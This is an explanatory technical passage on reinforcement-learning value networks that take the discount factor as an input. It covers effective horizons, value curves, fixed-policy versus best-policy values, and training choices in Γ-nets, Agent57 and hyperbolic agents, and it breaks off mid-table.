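# How far to trust value networks that take the discount factor as input, at horizons they were not trained on

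## Values, discount factors and networks that take the discount as an input

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns how to act from a numerical signal, called the reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. A game-playing program might receive 1 whenever its score goes up and 0 otherwise. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called a policy, and it gives the probability of each available action in every state.

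Many agents choose actions using an estimate of value, the expected discounted sum of future rewards from a state under a given policy. A reward at delay t is multiplied by γ to the power t, where γ is the discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1. Delay is the number of steps until the reward, starting at 0 for the next one. With γ = 0.9, the next reward is multiplied by 1, the one after it by 0.9 and the one after that by 0.81.

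In classical reinforcement learning, as Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, an agent discounts at a single timescale, so its value estimates apply only to that timescale. A smaller line of work uses discount-conditioned value networks, which take a state and a discount factor γ as input and return the state's value at that discount. Such a network returns a number for any γ, including one that never occurred in training, and the number alone doesn't show whether the estimate is reliable.

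### Effective horizon

If a process continues with probability γ after each step and otherwise stops, it lasts 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) steps on average. This is the effective horizon, τ. In *Gamma-Nets*, Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2020) built discount-conditioned value networks and tested them on Atari games and other tasks. They use γ and τ interchangeably as names for a prediction's timescale.

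| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon τ (steps) | Weight on a reward at delay 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.82 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.98 |

The effective horizon is an average, and rewards beyond it still count. At γ = 0.99, a reward at delay 100 has a weight of 0.37, and one at delay 300 has a weight of about 0.05. The common description of a value at γ = 0.99 as "the reward in the next 100 steps" is therefore inaccurate.

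The conversion from discount factor to horizon is also very uneven, so discount factors that are close together can have quite different horizons. All the discount factors from 0 to 0.5, half of the possible interval, have horizons between one and two steps. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 900 steps.

The last column of the table shows the value of a state from which the policy collects a single reward of 1 at delay 20 and nothing else. This value is γ²⁰, so a network's output can be checked against the exact answer at any discount.

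### The value as a power series

Fix a state s and a policy, and write cₜ for the expected reward at delay t. The value is then

V(s, γ) = c₀ + c₁γ + c₂γ² + c₃γ³ + …

The value is a power series in γ whose coefficients are the expected rewards at each delay. With bounded rewards, it converges for every γ below 1. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) proves a more general result for a finite set of states, in which the discount may differ between transitions. The matrix L contains each transition probability multiplied by its discount. If every eigenvalue of L is below 1 in absolute value, the value is finite and equals h + Lh + L²h + …, where h lists the reward in each state. With a constant discount, L is γ times the transition matrix P, so the term for delay t is γᵗPᵗh, where Pᵗh lists the expected rewards t steps ahead.

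For a fixed policy, the coefficients are expected rewards that do not depend on γ. Changing γ only reweights them, so the values of one state at different discounts are tightly related. If the policy changes with γ, the coefficients change too. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) gives an identity for one such relation. For a process that eventually ends, it expresses the undiscounted value as a series whose terms carry increasing powers of 1−γ and are built from quantities computed at any γ below 1. The conversion uses the transition probabilities, which someone with only a trained network normally lacks.

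A state's value curve is its value under a fixed policy as a function of γ. The curve starts at c₀, the expected next reward, when γ = 0. In the delay-20 example it starts at 0, is still below 0.001 at γ = 0.7, and then climbs steeply towards 1.

### The shape of the curve when rewards are not negative

Suppose that no coefficient is negative. The coefficients are expected rewards, so occasional penalties are allowed as long as the average reward at each delay is at least zero. Each term cₜγᵗ then stays level or rises as γ grows, so the value curve never falls. Each term is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. A sum of convex curves is convex, so the value curve is too.

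There is a further property, less obvious and more useful. Plot the logarithm of the value against the logarithm of γ, leaving out γ = 0 and assuming that the value is above zero. The slope of this plot is

(0·c₀ + 1·c₁γ + 2·c₂γ² + …) / (c₀ + c₁γ + c₂γ² + …)

which is an average delay, with each delay weighted by what it contributes to the value. Raising γ shifts weight towards later rewards, so the average can only stay put or grow. The logarithm of the value is therefore convex in the logarithm of γ. Differentiating once more gives the exact rate at which the slope grows: it is the variance of the delay under the same weights, and a variance is never negative.

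In the delay-20 example, the plot is a straight line with slope 20 and the variance is zero. With a reward of 1 at each of delays 5 and 20, the slope is about 7.6 at γ = 0.9 and 11.9 at γ = 0.99, and it approaches 12.5, the plain average of the two delays, as γ nears 1. Time readouts use this link between slope and delay to estimate, from values at several discounts, when reward will come.

These properties hold for the unscaled value. Researchers often plot or train on the value multiplied by 1−γ, as Sherstan and colleagues do, to keep short and long horizons on a similar scale, but the scaled curve can lose these properties. In the delay-20 example, the scaled value is (1−γ)γ²⁰, which rises until γ is about 0.952 and then falls towards zero. A reader who sees a published curve bend downwards should check the scaling before suspecting the network.

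### What a later penalty does

Now let the policy collect +1 at delay 5 and −1 at delay 20. The value is γ⁵ − γ²⁰. At short horizons the reward dominates, and at long horizons the penalty almost cancels it:

| γ | Value of +1 at delay 5 and −1 at delay 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.031 |
| 0.9 | 0.469 |
| 0.99 | 0.133 |
| 0.999 | 0.015 |

The curve peaks at γ ≈ 0.912, where γ¹⁵ equals one quarter, and then falls. It stops being convex earlier, at γ ≈ 0.822. The logarithm of the value is not convex in the logarithm of γ anywhere, because its slope decreases throughout. The slope is zero at the peak and negative beyond it, where it cannot be an average delay.

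With a penalty of −0.01 instead of −1, the value curve again rises and is convex throughout, but the log-log plot still bends the wrong way. An ordinary-looking value curve therefore doesn't rule out penalties. A dip in a network's value curve is evidence of a fitting error only where there is independent reason to think that expected rewards are non-negative, because in a task with penalties the dip may be correct.

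### TD error and bootstrapping

A network has to estimate these values from experience. One way is to wait until an episode ends and use the sum of the discounted rewards as the training target. Bootstrapping avoids the wait by using the next reward plus γ times the network's own value estimate at the next state as the target. This works because the true value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

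The gap between an estimate and its bootstrapped target is the TD error (TD stands for temporal difference):

TD error = reward + γ × V(next state, γ) − V(state, γ)

The delay-20 example can be treated as a corridor of 21 states, with the reward on leaving the last one. Suppose the agent keeps a table with one estimate per state, all starting at zero. On the first run every TD error is zero until the final step, where the reward arrives, the error is 1, and the estimate for the last state rises. On the second run the estimate for the state before it rises too, because its successor now has a positive estimate. If the agent updates only the state it has just left, the reward's influence moves back one state per run and reaches the start of the corridor on run 21. A neural network shares its weights across states, so the influence can spread sooner, including to states it should not affect.

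A transition does not depend on γ, so the same state, reward and next state can be used to compute a TD error for any discount. Only γ and the two value estimates in the error change. Sherstan and colleagues stress that a bootstrapped target is therefore available at every step for every fixed timescale, and their training method uses this to update the network at several discounts at once.

### A bank of heads or a single network

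The older way to obtain values at several discounts is to train a separate estimator for each. Each estimator, or fixed-discount head, may be a whole network or one output of a shared network. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) uses an ordered set of discounts and has each head predict the difference between one timescale and the next, so that the long-horizon estimates build on the short ones. Sets of these heads are still used, for example in *Multi-timescale Reinforcement Learning by Value Reconstruction*, where the heads estimate Q-values (the values of taking a particular action first) and a decoder reconstructs the sequence of rewards from them.

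A bank of predictors covers only its own discounts. To get a value in between, the user has to choose an interpolation rule, which can then be inspected. A discount-conditioned network interpolates inside its weights. It can replace many predictors, and nobody has to list the interesting timescales in advance. However, its output may contain approximation artifacts, which are features that come from the network's fitting or interpolation and not from the rewards it was trained on. Sherstan and colleagues set out to supply an agent's policy with predictions at many timescales. They concluded that several heads at fixed timescales currently seemed the best approach for this purpose, though a single network might do the same job with fewer weights.

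The idea of using one network for a whole family of value functions came from work on goals. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) started from Horde, an architecture that learns a separate value function for each goal, and replaced those functions with a single one, V(s, g; θ), where g describes the goal and θ is the network's weights. They argued that nearby goals have similar values, just as nearby states do, and that separate functions cannot share what they learn about this similarity. In their formalism, each goal already had its own discount and reward function. Sherstan and colleagues kept this design but replaced the goal input with γ. They also credit Xu and colleagues, who in 2018 gave γ as an input to value and policy networks in order to learn which discount an agent should use.

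Schaul and colleagues tested unseen goals in two ways. In a small grid world, they trained a network on a random half of all possible goals and tested it on the other half, where its values were good enough to be useful. They then trained on goals in three rooms of a four-room maze and tested on goals in the fourth. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour 100 per cent, the network scored 24 per cent. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (Arora, 2024) repeated the fourth-room test with a network that also represents multi-step skills, and reported near-optimal behaviour on three unseen goals, while Schaul and colleagues' 2015 design did worse. How well a network generalises beyond its training goals seems to depend a good deal on how it represents them.

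These results carry over to discounts only in part. Much of the work on goals scores behaviour, which can be good even when the values are inaccurate. In one of Schaul and colleagues' experiments, the policy had already reached optimal quality while the value error was still shrinking. But a value read off a network at γ = 0.97 has to be accurate itself. Discounts also have a structure that goals lack, because the true values at different discounts all come from one power series. An ordinary network does not enforce that structure. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) describes this kind of generalisation as relying on the interpolation power of a function approximator that receives the task description as input. That power depends on the fit, which can be good in one region and poor in another.

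### Discounts that training left out

The trained range is the interval from the lowest to the highest discount factor used in training. Suppose someone trains a network only at γ = 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, and it fits the delay-20 example exactly at all three. A query at 0.97 falls in a gap between trained discounts. The true value there, 0.54, lies between the trained values on either side, 0.36 and 0.82, but the network still has to learn how the value curves between them.

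A query at γ = 0.999 lies above the training range. In the delay-20 example, the true answer, 0.98, is not far from the trained value at 0.99, but this is an easy case. A reward of 1 at delay 1,000 contributes 0.00004 to the value at γ = 0.99 and 0.37 at γ = 0.999. Training at 0.99 and below does almost nothing to make the network represent such a reward, but the value at 0.999 depends heavily on it.

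At γ = 0.5, which is below the training range, the true value in the example is about one millionth. At low discounts the value depends mainly on the first few rewards, and at γ = 0 it is the expected next reward. Errors can still be large relative to the value. A network that returns 0.01 instead of one millionth is off by a factor of ten thousand.

Which of these cases arises depends on how the network was trained. Sherstan and colleagues included γ = 0 and γ = 0.99 in every update of their Atari networks and drew the other discounts at random from in between. Discounts can't be below 0 and the gaps between the trained ones are small, so the risk lies in discounts above 0.99. Their conclusion covers only predictions at any timescale "within the training regime of the network".

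A value read at an untrained discount is accurate if it matches the discounted reward that would actually follow from that state under that policy. Even an accurate value may not show what the agent expects. For their Atari tests, Sherstan and colleagues recorded the activity of a late layer in the network of each fully trained agent, then trained a separate discount-conditioned network on the recordings. The agents chose their actions from their own value estimates, without using the added network, so that network could predict reward at a horizon of 50 steps very well without the agent holding any such prediction. An inaccurate value may still show what the agent expects, because the agent can be wrong about its own future.

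## Deciding which policy the value describes

Value is defined for a particular policy, so "the value at γ = 0.9" is incomplete unless the policy is specified. It could mean the fixed-policy value, which is the discounted reward a given policy collects, even if the agent learned that policy for another discount. It could also mean the best-policy value, which is the discounted reward collected by the best policy for the discount in question. Changing γ can change the best policy and therefore the rewards it collects, while a fixed policy's stream of rewards stays the same.

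Someone who wants to know when an existing agent can expect reward needs fixed-policy values for the policy it follows. Best-policy values show how much reward an agent could get at each horizon if it optimized for that horizon.

### An early small reward or a late large one

Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 at delay 2 and a reward of 3 at delay 10, and there are no other rewards. The early reward is worth γ² and the late one 3γ¹⁰. These are equal when γ⁸ = 1/3, which gives γ ≈ 0.872, an effective horizon of about 8 steps. The early reward is the better choice below that discount factor, and the late one is better above it.

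| γ | Always take the early reward | Always take the late reward | Best policy for this γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.872 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1.80 |

The two middle columns are value curves of fixed policies, so they are smooth. The last column is the higher of the two at each discount factor. It has a kink at 0.872, where its slope jumps from about 1.7 to about 8.7.

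Kinks make it risky to interpolate between two known discounts. A straight line between the best-policy values at γ = 0.8 and 0.95 gives 1.41 at γ = 0.9, where the true value is 1.05. Part of this error would occur even without a kink, because a straight line between two points on a convex curve lies above the curve. The same interpolation gives 1.30 for the policy that always takes the late reward, and the remaining 0.11 comes from the switch in the best policy.

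Estimates of delay go wrong as well. On the log-log plot, the two fixed policies have slopes of 2 and 10, the delays of their rewards. Between discount factors of 0.8 and 0.95, the best-policy values have an average slope of 6.0, but neither policy gives a reward at delay 6.

Suppose an agent learned to act at γ = 0.95 and always goes for the late reward. At γ = 0.8, its policy is worth 0.32. A network that predicts the value of the best policy for each γ would return 0.64, which is correct for an agent that takes the early reward but about double the right answer for this one. Any error from this mix-up is an overestimate, because no policy can do better at a given γ than the best policy for that γ.

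The shape of the curve is little help in telling a fixed policy's value from the best policy's. With non-negative rewards, a fixed-policy curve never falls and is convex, both on ordinary axes and on a log-log plot. A best-policy curve is the maximum of several such curves, so it has the same properties.

Kinks also carry over to earlier states. If the agent reaches the choice after k steps, the value at the start is γᵏ times the value at the choice, and the kink stays at 0.872. A task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and each policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two different ratios of this kind are equal at only finitely many values of γ, so each state's value has finitely many kinks.

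That number can still be large. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) built Pathworld, a test environment where the agent picks one of several paths. Path i has length i² and pays i at its end. The best path changes from 1 to 2 at γ ≈ 0.794 and from 2 to 3 at γ ≈ 0.922. With seven or more paths, it changes four times between 0.95 and 0.99, from path 3 to path 7. The best-policy values at those two discounts alone would not reveal these four changes.

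### Whose action the bootstrapped target uses

The training method determines which policy's value a network learns, because it sets the action that the bootstrapped target assumes at the next state. If that is the action a given policy takes, the network learns that policy's value. In Q-learning, the target instead uses the highest Q-value over all actions at the next state. If it takes this maximum separately for each γ, the network learns the value of the best policy for each γ.

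In the example, with γ = 0.8, the target for the state one step before the choice is 0.26 if the target follows the policy that always takes the late reward, and 0.51 under Q-learning.

The discount-conditioned networks of Sherstan and colleagues learn the values of a fixed policy, because every training target uses a next state reached by the same policy, whatever the γ. In the Atari tests, that policy came from an already trained Rainbow agent (a deep Q-learning agent that combines several improvements to the basic method), which took its highest-valued action except for a random one with probability 0.0001. The network's value at γ = 0.5 therefore estimates how much reward this agent collects over a horizon of about two steps. A policy optimized for that horizon might collect more.

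In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018) gave both the policy and the value function γ as an input, because their agent adjusts its own discount while it learns. Without that input, a policy or value function fitted to short-sighted returns would suddenly fit poorly if γ moved close to 1. Changing the input from 0.9 to 0.99 changes how the agent acts as well as how it discounts, so the value at 0.9 is the value of the policy the network produces at 0.9.

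That is the value of the best policy only to the extent that this policy has become the best one for γ = 0.9. The update makes actions with higher returns more likely, but it also contains a term that affects how random the policy is, so training may not reach the best policy. Training also uses whichever γ is current, so the policy for a γ that the agent moved away from long ago may be out of date.

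*Agent57* (Badia, Piot et al., 2020) trains a Q-network for a family of 32 policies. The network takes an additional input, an index j that stands for a discount factor between 0.99 and 0.9999 and an exploration rate, which sets how much extra reward the agent gets for reaching novel states. The target uses the action with the highest Q-value for the same j, so each index has its own greedy policy. *Agent57* also pairs high discount factors with low exploration rates. A comparison between two indices can therefore reflect changes in policy and reward as well as in discount.

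Agent57 estimates game-reward and novelty-reward values with separate sets of weights, but both estimates assume the same target policy, which is greedy for the combined value. In a small test with a coin in an empty room, the episode ends when the agent takes the coin. A policy that ignores novelty walks straight to the coin and collects a game reward of 1. The best policy under a strong novelty reward avoids the coin, visits the rest of the room and collects a game reward of 0. The game-reward value of one state can thus differ greatly between two indices for reasons unrelated to discounting.

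At the start of each episode, Agent57 picks one index and acts on its values until the end, apart from some random actions. Only the values at that index describe the policy it is following. The network also gives no values between the trained discounts, because the index has only 32 settings. Badia and colleagues also tested a simpler agent without the novelty reward. The members of its family differ only in γ, so it is a cleaner example of best-policy values at several discounts.

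### The heads of the hyperbolic agent

Fedus and colleagues wanted an agent that discounts hyperbolically, giving a reward at delay t the weight 1/(1+kt) for some positive k. They cite evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount this way. With k = 1, the weight equals the unweighted average of γᵗ over discount factors γ from 0 to 1, so the hyperbolic value of a policy is the average height of its value curve. Their agent approximates this average with a weighted sum of Q-values from several fixed-discount heads that share one network.

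The derivation holds for a single policy shared by all the discount factors. But the heads learn by Q-learning, and in ordinary Q-learning each head's target would use the best action for that head's own γ. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) describes the method as combining the value functions of multiple agents with different discount factors, which is consistent with this reading. If the heads learn this way, their weighted sum need not be the value of any policy. In the example, the best-policy curve has an average height of 0.43, but taking the early reward has a hyperbolic value of only 1/3, and taking the late one has a value of 3/11, or 0.27. The average is higher than both because it counts the early reward at low γ and the late reward at high γ, and no agent can collect both.

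This problem doesn't show up in Pathworld because the agent makes one decision and then walks to the end of its path, so the value of each path is the same whichever action the later targets assume. Fedus and colleagues compared their estimates with exact values in Pathworld and found a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount. This is good evidence that a weighted sum of heads can approximate hyperbolic discounting when all the heads describe the same behaviour.

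Atari games, by contrast, offer new choices after nearly every action. The hyperbolic agent improved on Rainbow in 14 of 19 games. A second agent learned the same set of heads but acted on a single γ, and did nearly as well. The improvement therefore seems to come from training on many horizons at once, so it is only weak evidence that the mixed values are accurate.

### Why a mixture of discounts needs time in the state

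Mixing heads with different discount factors can make the agent's preferences change over time, even when all the heads describe one policy. With a single γ, the relative weight of two future rewards depends only on the time between them, so waiting doesn't change which one the agent should prefer. A hyperbolic mixture makes the relative weight also depend on how far away both rewards are, so the preference can reverse as they get closer.

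Suppose k = 1 and the agent starts five steps before the choice in the example. The early reward is then 7 steps away and worth 1/8, or 0.125, while the late reward is 15 steps away and worth 3/16, or about 0.19, so the best plan is to take the late reward. When the agent reaches the choice, the delays are 2 and 10 steps, and the early reward is worth about 0.33 and the late one about 0.27. The agent now takes the early reward instead, although nothing unexpected has happened.

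To stick to the plan, the agent needs to know how many steps have passed since the start, because the right action in a given state depends on that number. Moghimi and colleagues therefore add time to the state. Their equation for the optimal value replaces the constant γ with the ratio of the discount weight at step t+1 to the weight at step t. For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, this ratio rises from 1/2 at the first step to 10/11 at the tenth.

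An agent with several heads can make the correction by changing the heads' weights as the episode goes on. If the head for discount γᵢ has weight wᵢ at the start, its weight at step t is proportional to wᵢγᵢᵗ. With heads at discounts 0.8 and 0.95, the ratio of the 0.8 head's weight to the other's falls to 18 per cent of its starting value after ten steps.

The algorithm then finds the single best action for the reweighted mixture and uses it in the target of every head. All the heads therefore estimate values of the same policy at different discounts, which is what fixed-policy values require. The policy depends on the elapsed time and on a running total of past rewards, which the method needs to handle attitudes to risk. It also changes as the agent learns, so the heads estimate the values of the policy at that stage of training.

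This agent scored higher than a version without the time correction on 39 of 50 Atari games, and the median improvement was 18 per cent. It kept a considerable advantage when the uncorrected version received the elapsed time as an input. These runs used three random seeds per game and 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length. Higher game scores don't show that each head's value is accurate.

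The correction also assumes that the agent's preferences at the start of the episode are the ones that count. Moghimi and colleagues point to an alternative that treats the problem as a game between the agent's present and future selves. It looks for a policy that is stable between those selves, even if a different one would be better by the preferences at the start. Which policy is best for this mixture therefore depends on which criterion is used.

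### Finding out which meaning applies to a given network

The training code usually settles the question.

1. Find the line that computes the bootstrapped target and see which action it assumes at the next state. If the target simply uses the next state in the data, the value belongs to the policy that produced the data. A maximum over actions, taken separately at each γ, means best-policy values. If one action serves all the discounts, the values belong to the rule that picked that action.
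2. Check whether γ also feeds into the policy, and whether the reward changes along with it. If either is the case, the values at different γ don't form the value curve of one policy.
3. Check which policies produced the data. A network that learns from the stored experience of many older policies can end up with values that belong to none of them, unless the method corrects for the difference. Xu and colleagues and Badia and colleagues both use such corrections.
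4. Without the code, run the agent from a sample of states and add up its discounted rewards, once at the discount it acts on and once at a much lower one. If the network matches at the acting discount and is consistently too high at the other, it probably holds best-policy values, although a fitting error can look the same.

A change in the top-ranked action as γ varies does not show which policy the value describes. In the example, the Q-values of the two actions cross at γ ≈ 0.872 in a fixed-policy network too, because the agent makes no further decisions after choosing between them.

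## Training the network over a range of discounts

Every transition can train a discount-conditioned network at any discount, so its designer has to choose which discounts to use, how to encode them and how to weight them. These choices affect at which discounts the network is accurate, and Sherstan and colleagues compared several options for each. Later work also changed the training target so that long-horizon predictions build on short-horizon ones.

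### The Γ-net algorithm

Sherstan and colleagues call their networks Γ-nets, after the set Γ of discounts that each update uses. For every transition, training goes through these steps:

1. Observe a state, the action the policy takes there, the reward and the next state.
2. Choose a set of discounts Γ, which can differ from step to step.
3. For each γ in the set, compute V(state, γ) and V(next state, γ) and from them the TD error. If the episode has just ended, leave out the next-state value.
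4. Multiply each TD error by the gradient of V(state, γ), the direction in which the weights must move to raise that estimate, and add up the results.
5. Change the weights by this sum times a step size.

The next-state value acts as a fixed target, so the update moves only the estimate for the current state.

In the 21-state corridor of the delay-20 example, suppose the network returns the correct value of 1 for the last state at every discount, but 0 for the state before it. The step between them gives no reward. With Γ = {0, 0.5, 0.99}, the three TD errors are 0, 0.5 and 0.99. The estimate at γ = 0 is already right, and the other two must rise by different amounts.

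The network uses the same weights for every discount, so an update at a discount of 0.5 also shifts the estimate at 0.6, and an error at one discount can spread to others.

For Atari, Sherstan and colleagues trained a deep network on batches that paired 32 transitions with 8 discounts, giving 256 TD errors per batch. Each target combined four real rewards with a bootstrapped value from a periodically updated copy of the network. The replay buffer they started from (the store of past transitions) discounted those four rewards at one fixed γ, so they had to change it to return the rewards separately and apply each discount afterwards. Code without this change would train the network at every discount on rewards weighted for a single one, so it is worth checking for the change before using values from someone else's network.

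### The square wave, the robot arm and Atari

The square wave switches between +1 and −1 and repeats every 100 steps. Its exact discounted sums are easy to compute. At the start of a +1 half, the value is 1 at γ = 0 and 24.6 at γ = 0.99. Sherstan and colleagues trained a linear Γ-net for 50,000 steps, and it tracked the true values well at all the timescales tested. They ran every variant 100 times.

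For the robot arm, a person steered the shoulder and elbow by joystick for about 12 minutes, moving a rod around the inside of a wire maze 50 times. The predicted signal was the speed of the shoulder joint, so the "reward" here is a sensor reading. The arm reported 30 times a second, which makes a horizon of 100 steps about 3.3 seconds. Each update used 32 discounts with horizons from 1 to 100 steps, always including both ends. The comparison was a predictor with the same settings but one fixed discount and no discount input. The errors are sums of absolute differences from the true discounted sums:

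| γ | Horizon (steps) | Γ-net error | Fixed-discount error | Γ-net compared with fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1,025 | 1,124 | 9% lower |
| 0.9666 | 30 | 602 | 822 | 27% lower |
| 0.98333 | 60 | 379 | 440 | 14% lower |
| 0.99 | 100 | 273 | 253 | 8% higher |

The Γ-net did worse than a fixed-discount predictor only at the top of its trained range, even though every update included that discount. Its lead elsewhere may be partly due to extra training, since it learned from 32 TD errors per step and a fixed-discount predictor presumably learned from one. Sherstan and colleagues did not measure how much of the lead came from the extra training. They also measured the errors on the same recording they used to train the predictors, so the table shows how well each one fitted that data, not how well it would predict new movements.

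The Atari networks predicted the game reward of trained agents. The main results use a *Centipede* agent trained for 25 million frames, and further results use agents trained for 200 million frames on five games. Each Γ-net learned from 20 million frames, with six random seeds per variant. Sherstan and colleagues measured errors against average returns from replaying saved game situations, at nine horizons from 1 to 100 steps on *Centipede* and at five horizons in the other games.

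Sherstan and colleagues also trained a separate network of the same design for each of these horizons. They report "only a small cost in accuracy" for the Γ-net compared with these networks, although interpolating between the separate networks was more accurate than the Γ-net at the horizons in between. The plots show each error as a fraction of the worst variant's error at the same horizon, so readers can rank the variants but can't tell how many points of game score an estimate was off by.

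Most variants performed alike on Atari, so the comparisons that follow concern small differences.

### Drawing the discounts

Drawing γ uniformly may look neutral, but it concentrates training on very short horizons. Drawing the horizon τ uniformly does the reverse. For a range of horizons from 1 to 100 steps, the shares work out as follows:

| Horizon (steps) | Uniform in γ | Uniform in τ | Half from each |
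|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 50.5% | 1.0% | 25.8% |
| 2 to 10 | 40.4% | 8.1% | 24.2% |
| 10 to 50 | 8.1% | 40.4% | 24.2% |
| 50 to 100 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 25.8% |

Drawing half the discounts from each scale gives every band about a quarter of the training. Sherstan and colleagues used this mixture in their reference version. On Atari, each update used three discounts from each scale plus the two ends of the range, so an eighth of all training went to exactly γ = 0.99.

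The results mostly fit the table. On the square wave, drawing only from the γ scale gave lower errors at short horizons and higher errors at long ones than drawing only from the τ scale. The mixture tended to do about as well as the better of the two. On Atari, drawing only from the γ scale did worst overall, with the largest losses at long horizons. Neither the τ scale alone nor the mixture was clearly better across all games and horizons, but the mixture tended to do better at very short ones. Sherstan and colleagues recommend the mixture as the default, and the τ scale alone for users who care mainly about long horizons.

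Anyone using a network's predictions at a long horizon should therefore check how its designers sampled the discounts in training. If a paper reports only that the network was "trained on γ between 0 and 0.99", the share of draws with horizons above 50 steps could be 1 per cent or 50 per cent.

### Encoding the discount

The network also needs the discount in a form that lets it tell one horizon from another. The discounts 0.98 and 0.99 differ by 0.01 as raw numbers, but their horizons are 50 and 100 steps. Dividing τ by 100 separates them clearly, but then it squeezes the short horizons together:

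| γ | τ/100 | −log(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 3.91 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 4.61 |

Sherstan and colleagues tried giving the network γ alone, τ alone (divided by its maximum of 100) and both together. On the square wave, γ alone was better than τ alone at short horizons and worse at long ones, and using both gave the lowest errors at every horizon. On Atari, γ alone did worst in every game except *Asteroids*. The other two options performed similarly, but using both did better at very short horizons and varied less between runs.

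The last column of the table is the natural logarithm of the horizon. It rises by 0.69 each time the horizon doubles, so doublings are evenly spaced at short and long horizons. Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, used this logarithm in a network that takes γ as an input and predicts future states instead of values. They first turn γ into a vector of sine and cosine values at several frequencies, then append the three numbers [γ, 1−γ, −log(1−γ)] and pass the result through a small network. They report that the appended numbers made the model more sensitive to the discount, but they give no figures, and their ablation experiments test other parts of the system.

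### Joining the discount to the state

The Atari Γ-nets receive the state as 512 numbers recorded from the trained agent's network. Sherstan and colleagues tested several ways of combining these with the discount:

- appending γ and τ to the 512 numbers;
- appending 16 learned numbers computed from the discount, as Xu and colleagues had done;
- multiplying the 512 numbers one by one with a learned vector computed from the discount;
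- multiplying them by a 512 × 512 matrix computed from the discount.

The first three gave similar errors. The 16 learned numbers made results slightly more consistent between runs on *Centipede*, but not on the other games. The matrix version learned more slowly, took longer to compute and did markedly worse at the longer horizons. Sherstan and colleagues recommend simply appending γ and τ.

Farebrother and colleagues instead use the discount to scale and shift the activations of a layer, which is a standard technique. This is close to multiplying the features one by one, which made little difference on Atari. The two projects predict different things with different networks, so the choice of method could still matter for state prediction.

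### Scaling the loss by 1−γ

Values at long horizons are often much larger than values at short ones. If a policy earns a reward of 1 at every step, its value is 1 at γ = 0 and 100 at γ = 0.99. A 10 per cent error is then 0.1 at γ = 0 and 10 at γ = 0.99, which makes the squared error 10,000 times larger at the long horizon. Without a correction, errors at long horizons could largely determine the network's weights.

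Sherstan and colleagues considered the scaled prediction f(s, γ) = (1−γ)V(s, γ), which stays at 1 for every discount in this example. Its TD error is

(1−γ) × reward + γ × f(next state, γ) − f(state, γ)

Substituting (1−γ)V for f turns this into (1−γ) times the ordinary TD error of V. The network can therefore keep predicting the unscaled value, and the training code only has to multiply by 1−γ. At γ = 0.99, the squared error gets a weight of 0.01 if the code multiplies after squaring, and 0.0001 if it multiplies before.

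Scaling by 1−γ suits steady rewards better than rare ones. In the example with a 20-step delay, the value rises about sevenfold, from 0.12 at γ = 0.9 to 0.82 at γ = 0.99, while 1−γ falls tenfold. After scaling, the longer horizon therefore counts for less than the shorter one.

In the experiments, scaling had no consistent benefit. On the square wave, it lowered errors at short horizons and raised them at long ones. It clearly helped on *Centipede* with the 25-million-frame agent, especially at long horizons, which surprised Sherstan and colleagues. The other Atari games mostly repeated the square-wave pattern, with lower errors at short horizons and higher errors at middle and long ones. *Asteroids* was again a partial exception.

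Sherstan and colleagues call for further work on balancing the errors from different horizons. Until there is a better method, the longer-horizon estimates of a network trained with a scaled loss deserve more caution, as do the shorter-horizon estimates of a network trained without scaling.

### Predicting future states instead of values

Farebrother and colleagues study planning with existing policies, such as policies for walking to a given point in a maze. Their network learns where each policy leads over a range of horizons. Training uses no rewards, so a user can later apply the network to any reward that depends on the state.

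Suppose the process stops after each step with probability 1−γ. The network's task is to sample the state in which the process stops. The value then equals the average reward of the sampled states multiplied by 1/(1−γ). In the delay-20 example, the process stops on the rewarded state with probability (1−γ)γ²⁰, and multiplying by 1/(1−γ) gives γ²⁰, the value found earlier.

This multiplication magnifies any error in the average reward of the sampled states. At γ = 0.995 the factor is 200, so an error of 0.01 in that average becomes an error of 2 in the value.

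The network samples a plausible future state by moving random noise step by step in learned directions. Its inputs are the current state and action, a code for the policy, and the discount γ. Training again uses bootstrapping. The target is the observed next state with weight 1−γ and the network's own prediction from that state with weight γ.

### Linking a short discount to a long one

Long horizons are hard to learn this way. At γ = 0.99, 99 per cent of the target is the network's own prediction one step later, so small errors can build up. Farebrother and colleagues reduce this dependence with an exact equation between the predictions at a shorter discount β and a longer discount γ. It mixes three sources of samples:

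| Source of the sampled state | Weight | Weight at β = 0.9, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| The next state | 1−γ | 0.010 |
| A β-prediction made from the next state | γ(1−γ)/(1−β) | 0.099 |
| A γ-prediction made from a state that was itself a β-prediction from the next state | γ(γ−β)/(1−β) | 0.891 |

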